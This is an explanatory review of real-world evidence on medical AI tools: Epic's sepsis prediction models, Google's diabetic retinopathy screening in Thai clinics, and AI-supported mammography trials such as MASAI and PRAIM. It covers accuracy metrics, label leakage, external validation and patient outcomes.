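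The definition of sepsis also helps explain why the tool was less accurate than Epic claimed. Karandeep Singh, one of the leaders of the University of Michigan study, said in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and set its onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team instead used clinical criteria close to those of US public health agencies, and ignored scores from after onset. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

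Cull and colleagues later tested version 1 using diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. The drop to 0.63 in Michigan is therefore probably due largely to a harder prediction task. A hospital that read only Epic's figure would have had no reason to expect the drop.

### Accuracy before treatment begins

Even a clinical definition leaves a problem, because doctors often begin treatment before a patient meets it. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the definition. (Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen.) The researchers scored version 1 three times, each time excluding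 more of the later predictions.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than chance before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. Its inputs included antibiotics, so its score could rise because a doctor had already begun treatment. This is called label leakage, which means the inputs contain information about the outcome that would not be available when the prediction was needed.

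Leakage probably accounts for only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47, because any model has less data early in a stay. The typical patient with sepsis had 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when the criteria were met. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. On this rough comparison, the earlier timing could explain more than half of version 1's fall, and the rest is consistent with a reliance on clinicians' orders.

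*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) also found that version 1's alerts came late, with a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments in Houston. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Epic responded to Kamran and colleagues by saying that organisations using the model in practice had published evidence of better patient outcomes.

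### How Epic's other tools compare

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of Epic's models, covering 2.3 million patients, and pooled the results for five tools.

| Tool | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC from outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration index (intensive care or death) | 0.80 | 0.79 |
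| Sepsis model, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care index | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration index performed almost exactly as Epic had reported, which shows that a vendor's model built on data from a few hospitals can work elsewhere. But even this tool's AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.85 across individual studies and hospitals, so a pooled average is a poor guide to how it will perform at any one hospital.

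The pooled figure for sepsis is especially hard to interpret. It comes from three studies, two of them from Michigan with overlapping dates, so some patients were probably counted twice. The third covered nine hospitals, where the model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worst at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and best at the two where fewer than 5% did.

Epic told TechTarget that the studies mostly covered its first-generation models and that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*).

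### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees and was trained on sepsis cases identified by Sepsis-3, a clinical definition, instead of by billing codes. Hospitals can retrain it on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

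Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital encounters, including emergency visits, at four US health systems that had each retrained it locally. To compare the systems, the researchers found the threshold that detected 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
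|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV, per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| PPV, per prediction over four hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| AUROC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median warning before clinicians acted, hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

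Version 2 clearly outperformed version 1, which ran silently on the same patients and had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84. But the same score meant different things at different hospitals. Although Michigan and Emory had both retrained the model on their own patients, Michigan would have detected far fewer than 60% of its cases at Emory's threshold of 37.

The researchers also tested version 2 without the predictions it made after clinicians had recognised sepsis, which they dated to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Excluding these predictions lowered the AUROC by 0.03 at most. Version 2 still uses medications and procedures as inputs, so it can react to what clinicians do, but its accuracy seems to depend much less on that than version 1's did.

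However, this comparison is limited because clinicians' decisions are part of the Sepsis-3 label. A patient counts as having a suspected infection only if someone takes a culture and gives at least two doses of antibiotics. If clinicians never suspect or treat a patient's sepsis, the patient is labeled "no sepsis" and a correct alert counts as a false alarm. The study therefore cannot measure how well the tool finds cases that clinicians miss altogether.

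Doctors were also seeing the alerts, so an alert might have led a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which would help the patient meet the sepsis definition and make the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues think this had little effect, because recorded sepsis rates did not change and the hospitals had already been using version 1 alerts. The stable rate supports their view, but it doesn't rule out a change in which patients were labeled as having sepsis.

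### Cases left out of the score

The study excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic considers version 2's scores unreliable at that stage. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases.

To measure the share of all sepsis patients the tool warns about, these patients have to be counted as missed. Sensitivity would then be 0.60 × 0.70, or about 42%, at Michigan and about 54% at Emory. Excluding them makes the hospitals look more alike than they are, because the threshold was set to give each hospital 60% sensitivity among the remaining patients.

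The practical loss may be smaller than it appears from these figures, because someone who meets the criteria within an hour of arrival is often visibly ill, and staff may notice without software. But the excluded share depends on how fast a hospital can run a blood count, so two hospitals with identical patients and the same model could get different results.

### Scoring each patient or each prediction

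The two PPVs in the table differ so much because they come from different scoring methods. In encounter-level scoring, a patient counts as flagged if any score passes the threshold before sepsis begins, and the alert is correct if sepsis develops at any later point in the stay. In prediction-level scoring, every score counts separately, and a score above the threshold is correct only if sepsis begins within a set time.

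If a patient's score passes the threshold at 8 am and stays above it until sepsis begins at 8 pm, counting by encounter gives one correct alert. Counting by prediction gives 48 high scores, one every 15 minutes, and only the 16 from the last four hours count as correct. A patient whose score stays high for a whole day without sepsis adds one false alarm when counting by encounter and 96 when counting by prediction.

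Sepsis in the next four hours is also much rarer than sepsis at some point in the stay, so PPV falls, as it does for any less common disease. At the four health systems, clinicians would have to evaluate 24 to 69 high scores to find one case beginning within four hours, but only four to eight to find one over the rest of the stay. For version 1, Wong, Otles and colleagues had put the four-hour figure at 109 patients.

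The encounter-level figure is reasonable if an alert puts a patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay. If a nurse has to go to the bedside immediately after each alert, the four-hour figure is closer to the nurse's experience, though a hospital can silence repeat alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that silencing repeats for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were false.

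In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to the same 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston, where version 2 was running silently, without local retraining.

| | Per patient | Per prediction, over eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
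| PPV | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

The researchers argue that scoring by patient overstates the model's accuracy. For patients with sepsis, their analysis used the highest score from the eight hours before onset, which excludes any false alarms from earlier in the stay. Clinicians can't pick out those eight hours in advance because they don't know when sepsis will begin. Patients without sepsis also had fewer chances to trigger a false alarm because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

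The AUROC of 0.62 is well below the 0.75 to 0.86 that Wong, Currey and colleagues found when they scored each prediction over four hours. The lack of local retraining may be one reason. Another is that Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results. Sepsis and high scores were both most common soon after arrival, which raises an AUROC pooled across all hours but not one that compares patients at the same hour.

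Silencing alerts for eight hours lowered the AUROC further, to 0.53. Patients who developed sepsis often had an early false alarm, which silenced the alerts that would have come closer to onset.

### How the definition of sepsis changes the result

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) silently ran a locally trained version 2 of the model at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals. They measured its performance on the same 198,494 encounters under three definitions of sepsis.

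| Definition | Main purpose | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |

For the same model and patients, AUROC was highest under the SEP-1 definition, even though the model had been trained on Sepsis-3. SEP-1 cases may be easier to predict because the definition depends heavily on measurements such as temperature, heart rate and white-cell count, the kind of data the model receives. But a smaller share of alerts were correct under SEP-1 (PPV 6.8%) than under Sepsis-3 (11.4%), partly because fewer patients met the SEP-1 definition.

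The mix of patients mattered just as much. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition. Patients who are sent home are fairly easy to rank below patients with sepsis. Among the 43,247 patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for three-quarters of the sepsis cases, the AUROC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. To detect 69% of the sepsis cases in this group, the model had to flag 36% of the patients.

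The same effect may explain some of the variation in AUROC between the four health systems. At Emory and MetroHealth, where the AUROC was at least 0.90, half of all encounters lasted about five hours or less. At Michigan and Oregon, where it was 0.82 and 0.85, the median encounter lasted roughly a day. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting infections that patients arrive with than those that develop in hospital.

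Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran's test and found that the AUROC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when they excluded predictions made after the first order for a blood culture or antibiotics. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the study already set the onset of Sepsis-3 at the first qualifying culture or antibiotic. Few predictions would have come between the order and the onset, so excluding them could change the result very little.

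Excluding predictions made after the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. This could mean the model relies on signs that clinicians are already worried. But a measure of precision that usually rises with prevalence also went up, from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that this analysis included a larger share of patients with sepsis. That difference in case mix may explain part of the fall in AUROC.

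Even a perfect prediction of Sepsis-3 might come too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) showed 153 clinicians descriptions of eight real sepsis cases. The clinicians recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. In Dutta's study, version 2's median warning was 3.4 hours before onset. However, all eight cases in the survey were sepsis, and clinicians may be slower to treat on a ward where most feverish patients don't have it.

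### Do sepsis alerts help patients?

Several other models have performed well outside the hospitals that built them. Valan and colleagues (2025) reported that Sepsis Watch, developed at Duke University, had an AUROC of 0.906 to 0.960 at new sites. This is strong evidence that a sepsis model can stay accurate at new hospitals, though the figures aren't directly comparable with Epic's because patients and definitions differ. AUROC also doesn't measure whether using a model benefits patients.

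In one of the largest studies of patient outcomes with a sepsis alert, Adams and colleagues (2022) followed about 590,000 patients at five hospitals using TREWS, a system from Johns Hopkins University. They analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

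This comparison included only patients who had an alert, so it measures the benefit of a prompt response more than the benefit of having TREWS. Clinicians decided which alerts to confirm quickly. They may have been slower with patients who had confusing symptoms or several serious problems at once, and those patients might have died more often anyway. The researchers adjusted for recorded severity, but clinicians don't record everything they notice.

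Boussina and colleagues (2024) compared 6,217 patients with sepsis before and after two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego introduced the COMPOSER model. After its introduction, in-hospital mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected from the earlier trend, and more patients received the full set of recommended treatments. This design estimates the effect of introducing the tool, but anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed.

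Before-and-after studies of sepsis have a further weakness, because an alert can change who gets the diagnosis. Suppose a hospital records 100 sepsis cases a year and 12 of those patients die. After it introduces alerts, doctors test more people and find 20 additional, milder cases, all of whom survive. Mortality falls from 12% to 10%, although the number of deaths hasn't changed. Dutta and colleagues raise this concern about Cull's study, which found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts from version 1. That study also identified sepsis from billing codes. No one has shown that milder cases explain either result, but neither study's design can rule it out.

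A randomised trial avoids the problem if it enrols patients by the same rule in both groups. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran one in MetroHealth's emergency department, using version 1 of the Epic model. The system showed the alert to the clinical team and notified a pharmacist for about half of the 598 patients, and hid the alert for the rest. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks, compared with 22.5 days in the other group.

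The version that performed poorly in Michigan appears to have helped patients in Cleveland. It was probably more accurate there, since a later study in the same emergency department found an AUROC of 0.77. Notifying the pharmacist may also have helped, because the trial tested the alert and the notification together. The trial was small and took place at one hospital, and its result might not hold on wards, where it is harder to distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it.

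Dutta's and Wong's teams both say that version 2's effect on patients still needs study. The largest randomised trial, by Arabi and colleagues (2024), tested a much simpler tool. It introduced electronic sepsis screening in random order across 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia, with about 60,000 patients. The alerts used a bedside score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, with no machine learning. The adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with screening. If such a simple alert can reduce deaths, a new model needs to be tested against one as well as against no alert.

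## Image-reading AI in working clinics and screening programmes

A photograph of the eye doesn't list the tests and drugs a doctor has ordered, so a tool that reads it avoids much of the leakage that inflated the accuracy of version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model. The tool still needs someone to take a clear photograph. Google's system for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, did very well on stored photographs, but getting clear ones was later a problem in Thai clinics.

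### Google's retinal model on stored photographs

Gulshan and colleagues at Google described the first version of the company's retinopathy detection system in *JAMA* in 2016. They tested it on retinal photographs that at least seven US ophthalmologists had graded. The system detected moderate or worse retinopathy with a sensitivity and specificity above 90%, about as accurately as individual ophthalmologists.

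Thailand had a clear use for such a tool because it had only 1,500 ophthalmologists, half of them in Bangkok, for about 4.5 million people with diabetes, and its national programme screened fewer than half of those people each year. In *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2018) tested a newer version of the model on 25,326 photographs from the programme's archives. They compared it with 13 of the programme's graders, one from each health region, who included ophthalmologists, nurses and technicians.

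| Condition | Graders: sensitivity, specificity | Model: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or worse retinopathy | 74.0%, 98.2% | 97.0%, 95.7% |
| Macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina) | 61.3%, 99.2% | 94.0%, 98.2% |
| Severe or worse retinopathy, macular oedema or both | 60.3%, 99.7% | 92.7%, 97.6% |

The model's sensitivity for moderate or worse retinopathy also varied less across the regions, from 89% to 99%, compared with 41% to 95% for the graders.

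The reference standard probably made both the model and the grader look somewhat more accurate than they were. Retinal specialists settled their important disagreements. When the two agreed, the researchers treated the shared grade as correct, except in a small sample that the specialists checked, so a case that both had missed would usually count as correct. This should have little effect on the difference in accuracy between them. However, the specialists tended to favour referral in ambiguous cases, which would have helped the model because it flagged more patients than the grader did.

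### The photographs left out of the test

Of the 29,943 photographs from the archives, the team excluded 4,595 (15%) because the model, the grader or both rated them ungradable. Excluding such photographs is normal when measuring how well a model grades retinopathy, but a clinic can't exclude a patient whose photograph is blurred.

The consequences depend on what the clinic does next. Suppose it screens 1,000 patients, and 6% have sight-threatening disease, which is the researchers' estimate for Thailand. The model performs as in the last row of the table but can't grade photographs from 15% of patients, and the clinic refers all of those to an eye doctor. If the disease is equally common among them, the referrals are:

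| | Patients | Referred | Referred with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradable photographs | 850 | 66 | 47 |
| Ungradable photographs | 150 | 150 | 9 |
| All | 1,000 | 216 | 56 |

Among patients referred on the basis of gradable photographs, 71% have the disease. If the clinic also refers patients whose photographs can't be graded, the share falls to 26%, and most unnecessary referrals result from poor photographs rather than wrong diagnoses. The published sensitivity and specificity would be the same whether or not the clinic refers these patients. The calculation is rough because cataracts or bleeding in the eye can spoil a photograph, so disease may be more common in the ungradable group.

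The researchers had expected poor photographs and allowed for 20% when they planned the size of the study. But the comparison couldn't show how much trouble those photographs would cause patients and staff.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics. They found that clinics with limited resources struggled to produce photographs that met the model's threshold for image quality. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), Google's account of the eight months of fieldwork, reports that lighting varied between clinics and some photographs had blurs or dark areas. The system was cautious and called some of these ungradable, though a nurse or doctor used to the clinic's equipment might have been able to read them. Such disagreements could be frustrating.

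Under the original protocol, patients with ungradable photographs were automatically referred to an ophthalmologist. For some, that meant a long journey, a lost day of work and worry about a disease that no one had detected. The team changed the protocol so that eye specialists first reviewed the photograph alongside the patient's records. This removed needless referrals without changing the model, but it took up specialists' time, and the tool had been introduced because specialists were scarce.

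Slow internet connections were a separate problem. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, list them alongside camera faults, operator errors and the lack of a universal electronic record system. A slow connection can delay the result even when the photograph is readable. The nurses' main gain from the system was that they could identify a positive case and refer the patient immediately, so a delay reduces that benefit.

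### Live screening at nine Thai clinics

Google and its Thai partners also measured the model's accuracy in live use. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) covers 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The model gave its result during the visit, and a regional retina specialist then checked every photograph as a precaution. A separate panel of specialists supplied the reference standard.

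| Vision-threatening retinopathy | Model | Regional retina specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |

The model was significantly more sensitive than the specialists and had almost the same specificity. This was a harder comparison than the one in 2018, when many of the graders were not ophthalmologists. The model was therefore accurate for patients in ordinary Thai clinics, as it had been on archived photographs, despite the trouble with image quality.

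The evidence that the clinics overcame the problem itself is weaker. They referred 2,412 patients (31.5%), but that total combines referrals for eye disease, ungradable photographs and poor eyesight, so it doesn't show how many people travelled because of a bad photograph. The study also excluded patients whose eyes staff could not photograph.

Yuan and Lee argue that several expected benefits remained unproven. The study had no comparison group to test, for example, whether patients are more likely to attend a referral when they get the result on the spot. Yuan and Lee also point out that retina specialists did the human check, while the national programme relies on less specialised graders, so using those graders might lead to more false alarms. Patients whose disease the model detects still need treatment, which may be hard to get in a country with few specialists.

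### How much accuracy image readers lose elsewhere

The Thai model kept its accuracy in a new country, but many image-reading algorithms become less accurate in new settings. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies that tested 86 algorithms on both internal and external data. Of the 86 algorithms, 70 (81%) performed worse on the external data, 42 (49%) by at least 0.05 and 21 (24%) by at least 0.10.

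Yu and colleagues' abstract gives these losses only as points on a scale from 0 to 1. AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* identifies the measure as AUROC. It also reports that 46.5% of the algorithms changed by less than 0.05 in either direction and 4.6% improved by at least 0.05. Large losses are therefore common, but about half of the algorithms lost little or nothing.

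If changing hospitals made no difference, roughly half of the algorithms should have improved by chance, so the fact that 81% lost accuracy is strong evidence of a real tendency. The review found no explanation for which algorithms would be affected. Neither the size of the development dataset nor the number of hospitals that supplied it had a significant effect, according to Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*.

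An external test can also overstate a tool's performance. The algorithm that improved most was externally tested on a public collection of breast ultrasound images, which contained very straightforward examples.

A newer review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), reports smaller losses. It found a median fall in AUROC of about 0.03 in studies of CT and MRI models from January 2022 to June 2025. But only six studies met its criteria, far too few to show that newer models generalize better. The reviewers screened 318 records and rejected 211 for having no external validation.

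Suleman and colleagues also conclude that specificity falls more than sensitivity on external data. This conclusion depends almost entirely on one model for detecting neck fractures, whose specificity fell from 94% to 70% in older trauma patients while its sensitivity barely changed. That external test included only 50 patients without a fracture, so the true specificity could plausibly be from about 55% to 82%. Of the other three models with specificity figures, two improved slightly and one fell by one percentage point.

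The studies in both reviews mostly measured how well a model trained on one stored dataset performs on another. Only three of the studies in Yu's review collected any data prospectively, according to AuntMinnie, and all six in Suleman's were retrospective. Such tests can show that a model is less accurate on images from another scanner, but they would miss a problem like the one in Thailand if the researchers had already removed the unreadable images.

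### Early computer-aided detection in mammography

Breast screening provides the best evidence that image-reading AI can work in practice, but the first software for it was a disappointment. Computer-aided detection (CAD) marked possible cancers on mammograms (breast X-rays) for radiologists to check. Early tests had shown that it could mark cancers radiologists had missed on earlier films. The FDA approved the first system in 1998, and within about a decade US radiologists were using CAD for most screening mammograms.

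Large studies of CAD's effect came after much of this adoption. Fenton and colleagues (2007) compared results at 43 US facilities, seven of which introduced CAD during the study. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about 20%, with no significant change in the number of cancers found. Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied newer, digital mammograms at 66 facilities. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations both with and without CAD, and their sensitivity was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without.

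A mark on a cancer helps only if the radiologist acts on it. If five women in every 1,000 have cancer and the software makes one false mark per examination, a radiologist sees about 200 false marks for each cancer. Radiologists could easily start ignoring the marks, but taking them all seriously would mean recalling many healthy women. Testing the software alone on known cancers could not show how radiologists would respond.

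### The MASAI trial in Sweden

The MASAI trial tested a modern AI system before its screening programme adopted it. In much of Europe, two radiologists read each mammogram, which catches more cancers but takes a lot of scarce staff time. MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to this standard double reading or to reading supported by Transpara, a commercial AI system. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked.

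Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to read the images before turning on the marks. They had instructions to recall the 1% of women the software rated as highest risk for further tests, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

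*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported the trial's primary outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
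|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists found 76 more cancers and recalled 83 more women, so only seven more healthy women had to return for tests. Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings. The trial did not measure the time saved, which could be less than 44% if the remaining readings took longer.

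Some accounts put the increase in detection at 20% instead of 29%. The lower figure comes from an interim safety check on the first 80,033 women, which Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. At that stage the difference could still have been due to chance (p = 0.052).

The number of interval cancers matters because finding more cancers at screening isn't always a benefit. Some would never have caused symptoms, and treating those harms the patient without any benefit. If AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, fewer cancers should appear between screening rounds.

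The MASAI trial tested whether AI-supported reading would increase interval cancers by no more than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met this criterion but didn't establish a reduction. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), the breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez calls the 12% fall a clinically relevant improvement. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* more accurately describes it as non-significant.

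The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Screening with AI detected 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared later, so most of the extra cancers would probably have stayed unnoticed for at least two years. The next screening round might have found them, or they might never have caused harm. The higher sensitivity doesn't show which, because sensitivity here is the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening found, and it rises even if the additional cancers are harmless.

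The types of cancer are more reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not grown into the surrounding tissue. About half of those were high-grade, the kind more likely to become invasive, and there was no increase in the lowest grade. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48), though the researchers did not test whether chance could explain the difference.

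### PRAIM and radiologists who chose when to use AI

MASAI used one AI system, one make of mammography machine and 16 mostly experienced radiologists who read all the images at a single site. The German PRAIM study covered much more varied settings. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 461,818 women at 12 sites, with 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the AI system.

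Vara's software tagged 57% of examinations as normal because it rated them very unlikely to show cancer. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these to be clear, the software displayed an alert and marked the suspicious area, prompting the radiologist to reconsider. Two radiologists still read every mammogram.

The study was not randomised. Radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some used the AI viewer for examinations tagged normal and then switched to their usual software for the others, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a useful zoom function. The comparison group therefore contained more suspicious examinations. When the researchers learned of this during data collection, they changed their analysis to adjust for the AI's tag and for which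 radiologists had read the images.

| Per 1,000 women | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers detected, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and the recall rate was about the same. The adjustment more than doubled the gain in detection and removed an apparent increase in recalls, so the result depends heavily on whether the adjustment was right. The researchers tested the method on a placebo intervention, which should have had no effect, and found a difference of 0.8%. This supports the method, but the confidence interval was wide (−9.9% to 11.6%), so the test could have missed a moderate bias.

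The safety net provides more direct evidence. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the adjusted gain of 1.0. The second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway, although Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would have missed them without the safety net.

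More than half of PRAIM's gain came from in situ cancers, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be due to chance. Overdiagnosis is therefore a greater concern in PRAIM than in MASAI, and PRAIM had not yet reported interval cancers.

PRAIM also did not show that AI reduced the need for staff. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag, but the study couldn't measure reading times without AI. A hypothetical analysis estimated that workload would fall by 56.7% if radiologists did not read the examinations tagged normal. In that scenario, detection would still be 16.7% higher than with standard reading, and recalls 15% lower.

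### When the patients or the machines differ

A good result in a national programme may not apply to a specialist hospital. Researchers at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York tested Transpara 1.74A, a close relative of the software used in MASAI, before introducing it. Many of the hospital's patients had a history of breast cancer or a high lifetime risk. AuntMinnie's *AI's performance in clinical settings may differ from literature* (2025) reports the results, which Sarah Eskreis-Winkler presented at the RSNA radiology conference.

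The team assembled four groups of 200 mammograms. One group had cancers that radiologists had detected, and another had cancers they had missed. The other two had no cancer, and one of these came from women who had had breast-conserving treatment, in which surgeons remove a tumour but leave the rest of the breast. Surgery can leave scars and distortions that make later mammograms harder to read.

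The software gave a high-risk rating to 73% of the cancers that radiologists had detected and an intermediate rating to another 19%. For 80% of the detected cancers, it both gave at least an intermediate rating and marked the correct location. It gave a high-risk rating to 36% of the missed cancers.

The manufacturer's benchmark was for more than 90% of detected cancers to have an elevated risk score. The software met this benchmark if intermediate scores count as elevated, but fell well short if they don't. For comparison, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 1.7 gave its top score to 87.1% of detected cancers and 45.0% of interval cancers in Norway's national programme. If the top categories are equivalent, the gap between 73% and 87% is too large to be due to chance.

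Eskreis-Winkler warned that centres treating many women after breast-conserving surgery might see weaker performance than published studies report. This is plausible, but AuntMinnie gives no separate result for those women, so the size of the effect is unclear. Weaker performance would most likely mean more false alarms, since the women in that group had no cancer. MASAI also included women who had previously had breast cancer, but its main results combine them with everyone else.

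Different machines can cause problems even when the patients are similar. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography system on stored images from 115,973 women in the UK. Counting cancers that appeared in the following 39 months, the system found 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each image. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%.

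The team then ran the system silently at 12 London sites, using thresholds based on images from about 2016. In the first two weeks or so, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After the team reset the thresholds, the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%.

The AUROC was 0.98 on both the old and new images, so the system ranked mammograms equally well in both sets. But its scores had shifted upwards, probably in part because of newer machines. In the stored images, the system had recalled 10.9% of women examined on a newer model from one manufacturer and 6.3% of those examined on the older model. Anyone who monitored only the AUROC would have missed a large increase in false alarms.

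### Why mammography AI did better than early CAD

MASAI shows that one method of AI-supported mammogram reading found more cancers with fewer readings in one Swedish programme. PRAIM makes it likely that a different system can also raise detection in more varied conditions. Neither study tested the parts of its design separately, so any explanation of why they succeeded is partly inference.

Better software is probably a large part of the explanation. The developers of MASAI's system trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. The data included earlier mammograms showing cancers that radiologists had missed. However, no trial has compared the system directly with the old CAD software.

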